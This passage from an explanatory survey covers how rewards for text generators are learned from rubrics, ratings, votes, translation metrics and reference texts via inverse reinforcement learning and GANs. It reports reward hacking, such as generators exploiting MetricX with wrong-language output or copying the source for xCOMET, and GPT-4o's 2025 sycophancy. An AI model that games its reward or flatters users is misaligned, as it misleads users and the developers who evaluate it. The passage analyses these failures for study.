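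Developers can still use comparisons to train the model that writes the rubrics, as *C2* (2026) does with simple better-or-worse labels. Since a generated rubric may be poor, *C2*'s judge decides whether it is helpful or misleading before using it. Judges that only read an answer are also bad at checking mechanical requirements such as word limits, so *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the judge tools for this. Its 4-billion-parameter models, which score one answer at a time, agreed with human preferences more often on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric models that compare pairs. The advantage was clearest on following instructions.

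A small model can serve as the judge without writing out its verdicts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a generator on science questions, and the judge was a probe, a small classifier that takes the internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter model as input. The generator's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, the score reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

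*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a rubric-based reward depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Baldo and colleagues add that a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include, and they cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly even when rating answers against a shared rubric.

For maths and code, verifiers have largely replaced reward models fitted to comparisons, and Baldo and colleagues call verifiers the standard there. They still use preference models for counselling and fiction, where people can often recognise the better text without being able to list what makes it better.

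## Using ratings, votes and other existing labels as a reward

Researchers rate summaries to evaluate summarisers, translators mark errors to rank translation systems, moderators flag comments, and readers vote on stories. A developer can turn existing labels like these into a reward by training a model to predict the label from the text, then using its predictions to score the generator's output. How well this works depends largely on what the label measured.

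### Regression on quality ratings

When the label is a number, the simplest method is regression. If people gave text y a rating s for input x, the reward model r is fitted by minimising the mean squared error over N rated texts:

L = (1/N) Σ (r(x,y) − s)².

Suppose five people rate a summary 1, 1, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.4, so a prediction of 0.1 adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the prediction has a fixed zero and unit, so scores for different articles are on the same scale.

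In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward for news summaries from ratings collected for an earlier study of evaluation metrics. That study covered 500 articles, each with one human-written and four machine-written summaries, and five crowd workers rated every summary from −1 to 1. Böhm and colleagues used the average rating for overall quality. With only 2,500 examples, they left the pretrained language model BERT unchanged and trained a small network on top of it.

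They also tried a pairwise version. Five summaries of an article form ten pairs, and the ratings show which summary in each pair is better, so the Bradley–Terry loss applies. The table compares both versions with ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with a reference. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Share of summaries it picked as good that people also rated good |
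|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Learned by regression | 0.49 | 54% |
| Learned from pairs | 0.51 | 56% |

Böhm and colleagues then replaced ROUGE with the pairwise reward in an existing summariser. Three readers rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale of 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, although the ROUGE scores fell. The sample is small, but the summariser was otherwise nearly the same, so most of the improvement probably came from the reward.

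The crowd workers had rated fluency, redundancy and overall quality, but had not been asked separately about accuracy. The new summariser made factual errors. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time after Mayweather was late for a workout, and the summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. This error came from a rephrasing component that the reward did not train, but a reward learned from these ratings might not have penalised it much.

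### Ratings against pairwise judgements in translation

Böhm and colleagues derived their pairs from ratings, so their experiment does not show whether it is better to ask people for ratings or for choices between pairs. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between pairs of them. Some items appeared twice to measure how consistent each person was.

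| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after standardising each person's ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement after also dropping the least consistent people | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Consistency of each person with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Correlation of the learned reward with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

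On the agreement scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Standardising a person's ratings means subtracting their average and dividing by their spread, which corrects for people who are generally harsh or generous. Pairwise choices have no equivalent correction. People were more consistent with themselves when making pairwise choices than when rating, but with so few participants this difference could be due to chance.

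The reward learned from ratings did slightly better, although both learned rewards correlated only weakly with quality. To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also had to draw about 80% of the reward model's training examples from automatically scored translations. Even so, using a learned reward was better than training the generator directly on the 800 rated translations, which reached a BLEU of only 27.5. The reward model could score as many new translations as the generator produced. Reference translations for the new domain would have helped far more, raising BLEU by as much as 7 points.

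These raters were recruited and instructed, unlike the users who supplied ratings for an earlier project by the same group. In that project, the group tried to improve an online shop's translation system using 148,000 star ratings that users had left on about 70,000 product titles, but the attempt failed. Simulated ratings worked in the same setting, so the researchers attributed the failure to the unreliability of the real ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this case as evidence that noisy user feedback can prevent learning completely.

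### Classifiers for a single attribute

Some labels record whether a text has a property, such as positive sentiment or toxicity. A classifier trained on them gives a probability p that a new text has the property. The developer can use p as the reward, or 1 − p if the property is unwanted. Another option is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Moving from p = 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds, so training on log-odds keeps pushing the generator towards extreme examples.

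A label covers only the chosen property. A moderator's flag records that someone found a comment offensive, so a generator rewarded only for low toxicity can score well with bland or empty replies. This limitation may also explain why human choices made a better reward than a sentiment classifier in Ziegler and colleagues' fiction experiment.

Classifiers can also check a text against its source. Böhm and colleagues describe a 2018 summariser whose reward included an entailment classifier, trained on sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The summariser achieved a record ROUGE score, but its developers did not ask people to judge the summaries. Attribute classifiers are probably most useful when added to a broader reward to enforce a requirement it misses.

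### Learned translation metrics

Machine translation has an unusually large stock of quality labels, because people evaluate the entries in the annual WMT competition. Some evaluators give each translation an overall score, a method called direct assessment. Others use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they mark each error and its severity, and a formula converts the marks into a penalty. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes how COMET, a neural metric, learns to predict these judgements from the source text, the translation and a reference translation.

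COMET-Kiwi, a related metric, doesn't need a reference translation, so it can serve as a reward wherever there are sentences to translate. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared it with two newer reward models, both much larger language models, at picking the translation that people had rated higher. COMET-Kiwi did about as well on German and better on Chinese.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used COMET-Kiwi to train NLLB-200, a model covering about 200 languages, on about 1,000 English sentences without translations. The reward averaged COMET-Kiwi's score with a measure of how similar the source and translation were in meaning. Translations into all 13 languages tested improved on a separate measure of overlap with reference translations. Traditional Chinese, where the model had been weakest,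 gained up to 5.0 points. Arabic gained only 0.1, compared with 1.3 from supervised fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the small gain partly to the model already translating well into Arabic and partly to COMET-Kiwi being less reliable for that language.

Google combined several learned scores to train TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models. According to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the rewards included MetricX, which predicts the MQM penalty for a whole translation, and AutoMQM, which marks individual errors so that training can penalise the words responsible. Google added a separate judge for phrases a native speaker would not use.

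MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs tested, but MetricX had also been used as a reward in training. Professional translators compared the largest model with the original Gemma 3 in ten pairs, on different texts. They found improvement in seven pairs and essentially no change in the two pairs translating into German. Japanese to English got worse because the model mistranslated more names. The translators found essentially no change for English to German even though the MetricX penalty had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19.

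### Pairs built from reader votes

Raw vote counts depend on how many people saw a text. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built a story reward from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and readers upvote them. Pairing stories written for the same prompt, and treating the one with more votes as better, removes the effect of the prompt's popularity. But older stories have had more time to collect votes, and longer stories tend to win.

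The researchers therefore discarded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes was also the newer one, so extra time to collect votes could not explain its lead. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, which were more recent.

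An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with a Bradley–Terry loss picked the higher-voted story in 78% of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose models tested without further training, reached 73%. A reward model trained to write out its reasoning before choosing reached only 72%.

To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained smaller reward models on less filtered data. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting time, and at 70% with that rule but no correction for length, even though both datasets were many times larger than the fully filtered one. The fully filtered data had some advantage because the test set went through the same filters. But the model trained without length correction strongly preferred longer stories, which would be a serious fault in a reward.

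Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what readers had voted for. The winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke, while many losing stories felt dry or confusing. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-class, and that people also upvote for social reasons. A reward learned from these votes may score a quiet story too low even if it would suit other readers.

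### Texts the labellers never saw

A learned reward becomes less reliable as the generator's outputs become less like the labelled texts. Existing labels make this worse because they belong to texts by other authors or systems, and researchers can't ask the original raters, such as Reddit readers in 2016, to judge the generator's latest outputs.

LitBench shows some of this loss before any reinforcement learning. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories each, then showed crowd workers the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The workers chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. A reliable reward model should easily separate the best of so many stories from the worst, though the workers may also have had different tastes from Reddit's voters. Baldo and colleagues later trained a story-writing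 model against this reward model, and the story-writing model eventually learned to game the score.

The failure can be much worse in translation. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model with MetricX as its only reward, and the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. MetricX receives the source and the translation but not the name of the requested language, so a good translation into the wrong language can score well. Competition entries are presumably almost always in the right language, so the human ratings would contain few examples of this mistake.

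Liu and colleagues fixed most of the problem by adding a language classifier, which gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible MetricX score, and a word-matching score, which penalised missing or added content. Wrong-language outputs fell to 4%. People preferred the new model's translation in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and the original model's in 24%. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%.

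Other developers have added similar safeguards. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes a translation model trained with xCOMET, another learned metric, plus a penalty for repetition, which tended to appear late in training. *TAPO* (2026), which used translation rewards to improve multilingual maths reasoning, found that a generator could often get a high xCOMET score by copying the source text, and that COMET-Kiwi was harder to exploit. Kreutzer and colleagues made the generator sample mostly its likelier translations, so that it stayed close to the kind of text the reward model had learned from. This reduces the risk of the generator exploiting the reward model, but also limits how much it can explore.

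### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Recent labels on a developer's own system avoid much of this mismatch, but they can still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

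OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

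Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs reward, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training now favours flattery even though neither reward has changed.

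The update's changes to how the model used memory and newer data may also have contributed to the problem. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user results,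 and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change is harder to make, because a reward model needs a label for each text it learns from, and a user's opinion of ChatGPT after several months is not about any single answer.

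## Inferring a reward from example texts, and the link to GANs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. For text, the examples are reference texts, such as an archive of good summaries that nobody has rated or compared. A reward that gives every possible text the same score makes these summaries optimal, but it is useless because it makes gibberish optimal too. IRL therefore needs an assumption about how the writers' choices depended on quality.

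### The maximum entropy assumption

Maximum entropy IRL assumes that people write good texts more often than bad ones, but don't always write the best one. The probability of a text y grows exponentially with its reward R(y):

p_R(y) = exp(R(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ_y exp(R(y)).

One extra point of reward makes a text about 2.7 times as likely. Among all distributions with the same average reward, this one has the highest entropy (it is the most spread out), which gives the method its name. It is also the best generator under a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every text the same probability. Reinforcement learning derives a generator from a known reward, and IRL does the reverse by inferring the reward from example texts.

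The developer fits R by maximum likelihood, choosing its parameters to make the reference texts as probable as possible. Since log p_R(y) = R(y) − log Z, raising the reward of every text achieves nothing, because Z rises too. The slope of log Z is

∇log Z = Σ_y exp(R(y))·∇R(y) / Z = Σ_y p_R(y)·∇R(y),

which is the average of ∇R over texts drawn from p_R. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

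∇L = (average of ∇R over reference texts) − (average of ∇R over texts drawn from p_R).

Each update raises the reward of texts that people wrote and lowers the reward of texts that the current reward makes likely. These two changes cancel when p_R matches the reference texts in every respect that R can represent.

The first average is easy to compute, but the second needs samples from p_R, and Z is a sum over every possible text. The generator can supply the samples. It writes text y with probability q(y), which is usually the wrong frequency, so each sample gets a weight to correct for this:

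w(y) = exp(R(y)) / (Z·q(y)).

The average of exp(R(y))/q(y) over the same samples is an estimate of Z. This technique is called importance sampling. A text that is half as likely under the generator as under p_R counts double.

### A language with three sentences

Suppose a language has only three sentences, A, B and C, and the reward is a table with one adjustable score per sentence. All scores start at 0, so exp(R) = 1 for every sentence, Z = 3, and each sentence has a probability of one third under p_R. The gradient for each score is then that sentence's share of the reference texts minus one third.

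| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reference texts | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Generator's probability q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability under p_R when R = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gradient when R = 0 | +0.267 | −0.033 | −0.233 |

Ten typical samples from the generator would contain A twice, B three times and C five times. The values of exp(R)/q are 5 for A, 3.33 for B and 2 for C, so each sentence contributes 10 to the total. The average over ten samples is 3, which is the correct Z, and each sentence gets a third of the weight. Without the weights, the second term would be the generator's frequencies, and the gradient would be +0.4 for A, 0 for B and −0.4 for C.

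After one update with a step size of 1, p_R gives the sentences probabilities of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26. Repeated updates bring them to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rewards are then the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, plus any constant.

Importance sampling breaks down on long texts. If p_R gives each of 400 tokens a probability 2% higher than the generator does, the weight of the whole text is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,750, and a handful of samples can dominate the estimate. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes how guided cost learning, an earlier robotics algorithm, deals with this. It mixes the expert's examples into the samples and keeps training the generator towards the current reward, which makes the weights more equal. If q equals p_R, every weight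 is 1. The algorithm therefore alternates between fitting the reward with the generator held fixed and training the generator with the reward held fixed.

### The GAN game

GANs arrived at the same alternation by another route. In *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), a discriminator D receives a sample and returns the probability that it came from the real data and not from the generator. Applied to text, its loss is

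L_D = −(average of log D(y) over reference texts) − (average of log(1 − D(y)) over generated texts).

The generator is trained against the discriminator, to produce samples that it classifies as real. An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradient because pixel values are continuous. Words are discrete, so text generators usually treat the discriminator's output as a reward and use the policy gradient.

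Let p(y) be the share of reference texts that are y. The terms of the loss that involve y are −p(y)·log D(y) − q(y)·log(1 − D(y)). Setting the slope to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

In the three-sentence language, the discriminator outputs 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.17 for C. The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), equal log(p/q), which is 1.10 for A, 0 for B and −1.61 for C. They are positive for sentences the generator produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often.

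These log-odds make a good reward because a single ideal update would make the generator match the distribution of the reference texts exactly. With the current generator as the reference model and β = 1, the KL formula gives probabilities of 0.2·e^1.10 = 0.6 for A, 0.3·e⁰ = 0.3 for B and 0.5·e^(−1.61) = 0.1 for C. Real generators take smaller steps, and each step leaves the discriminator slightly out of date.

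*Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that if the discriminator is always the best possible, the generator reaches its optimum only when q = p. The generator's loss against that discriminator depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture. In the example, the best discriminator's loss starts at 1.14 and rises to log 4, or 1.39, when the generator matches the data and the discriminator can only guess. However, the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the convergence proof assumes direct updates to the functions themselves, so it does not apply to real training, which updates the parameters of neural networks.

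### Where the two methods coincide

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio p/q, which depends on the generator's habits as well as on the reference texts. But a language model can report q(y) exactly, by multiplying its next-token probabilities. Finn and colleagues use this in a modified discriminator that learns only the part it doesn't know:

D(y) = (exp(R(y))/Z) / (exp(R(y))/Z + q(y)).

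Its log-odds are R(y) − log Z − log q(y). In practice, this is an ordinary classifier with log q(y) subtracted from its score before the score is converted to a probability. The classifier learns log Z as a bias term.

Finn and colleagues prove that a GAN with this discriminator is the same algorithm as guided cost learning. The proof has three parts:

1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate, computed on an equal mixture of reference and generated texts.
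2. At that value of Z, improving the discriminator changes R in exactly the same direction as maximum entropy IRL does.
3. Training the generator to maximise the log-odds is the same as maximising the average of R(y) − log q(y), since log Z is fixed while the generator trains. This is reward plus entropy, and its optimum is p_R.

The equivalence depends on the generator's loss. The original GAN loss uses only log(1 − D), while Finn and colleagues use the full log-odds, which also give a stronger training signal when the generator's samples are easy to recognise.

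In the three-sentence language, adding log q back to the log-odds gives 1.10 − 1.61 = −0.51 for A, 0 − 1.20 = −1.20 for B and −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30 for C. These match the rewards from maximum entropy IRL, up to rounding.

### Keeping the reward after training

The choice of discriminator matters if the developer wants to reuse the reward. The table shows the best discriminator for the three-sentence language before training and once the generator matches the reference texts.

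| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before training | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Log-odds before training | 1.10 | 0 | −1.61 |
| Log-odds + log q before training | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Output after training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-odds + log q after training | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses the ordinary discriminator. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) question the need to infer a reward when the aim is usually just to imitate the expert. They prove that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, which for text is the distribution of prefixes and next words. The match is exact if the reward is unrestricted. With a finite archive, an exact match would be useless because the generator would never write anything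 that the archive did not contain. GAIL therefore minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's and the expert's occupancy measures, with an entropy bonus, rather than requiring an exact match.

A perfectly trained GAIL discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so it can't train another generator. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL, because GAIL doesn't recover a reward. A discriminator saved earlier doesn't solve the problem, because its scores partly reflect the faults of one generator. Before training, A's log-odds exceed C's by 2.71, but their inferred rewards differ by only 1.79. The difference comes from the generator overusing C.

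Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to keep a reusable reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that scoring whole sequences of actions, as Finn and colleagues proposed, was too noisy to work well. AIRL scores one step at a time and fills in the probability of the action a in state s:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

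At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities. This tells a new learner to copy the expert but doesn't reveal what the expert was trying to achieve. The underlying difficulty is reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, the reward

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same optimal policy as r, where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. An expert's behaviour can't reveal which of these rewards is the original. The choice matters if the environment changes, because a shaped reward may then lead to the wrong behaviour.

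AIRL therefore splits f into g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s), so that h can represent the shaping and g the reward. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers it up to a constant. In simulated control tasks, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL in the original environment and much better when the dynamics changed.

The dynamics of text never change. The state contains every word so far, including the latest action, so restricting g to the state rules out very little. With γ = 1, the shaping terms cancel when summed over a text, so they change its total reward only by a constant that depends on the prompt. AIRL's more useful feature for text is that it accounts for the generator's probabilities, which stops the reward from fading as the generator improves.

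### Reading a reward off a fine-tuned model

These methods all train a separate reward model. Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, instead derive a reward for every token from the logits of a generator trained with ordinary likelihood training, also called teacher forcing. Logits are the raw scores f(s,a) that the generator turns into next-token probabilities.

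Suppose writers choose each token with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward from choosing token a and then continuing well. The next state in text is certain, so fitting Q to the reference texts by maximum likelihood gives the usual training loss plus a constant. The logits can therefore stand in for Q. Subtracting the best value available after the token leaves the reward for the token itself:

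r(s,a) = f(s,a) − max over a′ of f(s+a, a′).

Suppose "blue" has a logit of 4 after "the sky is", and the highest logit after "the sky is blue" is 3. The reward for "blue" is then 4 − 3 = 1. Adding 10 to every logit after "the sky is blue" leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the reward for "blue" falls to −9 and the reward for the next token rises by 10. This is reward shaping again, and Hao and colleagues prove that the change doesn't affect the generator that training produces.

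They tested the method on dialogue. After fine-tuning a T5 model on about 60,000 exchanges, they trained it with the induced reward on a million film-subtitle lines without replies. BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs, rose from 8.96 to 11.02. Fine-tuning on the model's own replies to those lines reached 9.10, and a reward learned by regression reached 10.34. The gain on paraphrasing was small, from 23.27 to 23.78 on a version of BLEU that penalises copying the input. All these results are BLEU scores, which don't measure whether people would prefer the new replies.

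Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a smoother measure of a state's value, V(s) = log Σ_a exp(f(s,a)). The generator's log-probability for a token is f(s,a) − V(s). If the token's reward is f(s,a) − V(s+a), then

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s+a) − V(s).

Adding up this reward over a whole text cancels every V except the prompt's. The total reward is therefore the text's log-probability plus a constant, as in maximum entropy IRL, where R(y) = log p_R(y) + log Z. Li and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that learns Q and computes the reward from it.

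This reward can't improve the generator by itself. If the reward is the fine-tuned model's log-probability, the best generator for reward plus entropy is the same fine-tuned model. Removing the entropy term doesn't help much, because every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so training would favour very short texts. Li and colleagues instead compare the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

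r̂(s,a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one test, changing the multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct calculation of overtime pay gave the wrong digit a low reward and barely changed the rewards of most other tokens.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 reference answers, then trained them with this reward on the same prompts. The models improved consistently on instruction-following benchmarks. The second stage used no new reference texts, so the improvement must come from comparing the two copies. With a KL penalty of weight β towards the final model, the best generator is proportional to π_final·(π_final/π_half)^(1/β). The method therefore continues the change that fine-tuning was making, which helps only while that change is an improvement.

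### What alternating training can add to likelihood

If the generator and reward model can represent anything, alternating training has the same optimum as likelihood training. In the three-sentence language, both end at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but likelihood training needs no second model or sampling.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for human comparisons. If the available reward functions are exactly the log-probabilities that the generator could express, then fitting a reward to the comparisons and maximising reward plus entropy gives the same generator as fitting the generator to the comparisons directly.

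They also analyse self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which treats each reference text as the preferred answer and the generator's own text as the rejected one. In a simplified version, each update raises the log-probability of reference texts and lowers that of generated ones. The second part has no effect on average, because

Σ_y q(y)·∇log q(y) = ∇Σ_y q(y) = ∇1 = 0.

This reduces to ordinary fine-tuning with extra noise from the samples. More generally, a generator's samples contain no new information about what people wrote or preferred, so any benefit from alternating training must come from something these idealized results leave out.

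One such thing is limited capacity. Suppose half of the reference greetings are "good morning" and half are "buenos días", and a weak generator has to choose each word independently. Likelihood training sets both choices to 50–50, so half of its greetings are mixtures such as "good días". Producing only "good morning" would give the Spanish greeting zero probability and make the loss infinite. But a good discriminator gives the mixtures an extremely low reward. Training on its log-odds minimises KL(q ‖ p), which heavily penalises texts that people never write, so the generator learns to produce just one of the real greetings.

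Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking, and considers mass-covering methods better suited to closed-ended tasks. Mode-seeking makes the generator's output less varied and, in the extreme case called mode collapse, limits it to a few kinds of text. A large language model can easily handle two greetings, so the benefit of mode-seeking is probably smaller now than when Finn and colleagues described it.

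Another common argument is that training a generator on its own output teaches it to recover from mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to language models, which can't delete a word once they have written it. The argument is more plausible for reasoning models, which can correct an error later in the text.

### Whether checking is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that many tasks have a generation–verification gap, meaning a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce. In a maze, for example, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A fairly small dataset may therefore be enough to learn a simple reward but not a good generator. Reinforcement learning then searches only for generators that are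 optimal under simple rewards, a much smaller set than all possible generators.

The argument has a gap, because a reward model is usually as large as the generator and can represent equally complicated functions. To fill it, Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that neural networks of any size tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions.

They tested the idea on Reddit summaries with Pythia language models. The offline method trained the generator directly on human comparisons with DPO. The online method fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the generator, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both methods used the same starting model and training settings. GPT-4o preferred the online method's summaries. Online training improved even a generator that had already been trained with offline DPO.

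Several other explanations fitted the results less well. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples didn't help just by making training easier. The advantage of reward models remained when all the comparisons came from one generator, which suggests that it didn't depend on learning from more varied data. Both methods also used the same KL-style regularisation, so that alone can't explain the difference.

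Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between checking a summary and writing one. First, they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as checking. Online training improved the win rate by only about 1%. Next, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric. A reward model can predict this score perfectly only if it has learned the reference summary, and a generator that had learned it could simply copy it. Online training did not improve the results here, although another round of offline training improved them slightly.

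These are good tests because the explanation could have failed them. However, shortening the summaries to two words also leaves less room for any method to improve, and the two-word experiment used GPT-4o both to supply the preferences and to judge the results. The explanation also predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points at every dataset size tested. Swamy and colleagues say that even the full dataset was probably too small to show the decline. Their experiments used comparisons, not reference texts, and they extend the argument to IRL by analogy.

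Swamy and colleagues also cite the lower accuracy of the reward implied by a DPO-trained generator as evidence that the generator has the harder task. Razin and colleagues, whose model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles without being able to produce one, disagree. They prove that correct answers can outscore all others by a margin δ even when their total probability grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ = β, the probability of a one-in-a-billion answer needs to rise to at most about 2.7 in a billion. Their proof doesn't disprove the broader claim that good rewards are easier to learn than good generators.

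### Later evidence on the gap

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, presents this explanation as a reason why reinforcement learning outperforms fine-tuning. It also presents a separate proof that methods with a verifier have a theoretical advantage over imitation. But experiments suggest that the gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning varies across tasks and models.

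Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the generator. For maths, by contrast, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the generator. Its main experiments trained a 1.7-billion-parameter generator with a 32-billion-parameter judge. When the researchers instead trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own responses, the generator did no better than with the same judge untrained. For factual questions, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a gap between generation and verification only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training, and it cites other work in which models generated better than they verified.

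Two studies suggest that larger models get more out of a learned judge but may depend less on fresh samples. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained generators on tasks without a verifier, including fiction, by having a model compare their answers in pairs. The trained generator's win rate against its starting model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, found that the advantage of online training over offline DPO shrank from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. These results are compatible because the first compares training with no training, while the second compares two kinds of training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also found that fully online training may be unnecessary, since occasional updates to the sampling model were enough to beat offline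 DPO by a wide margin.

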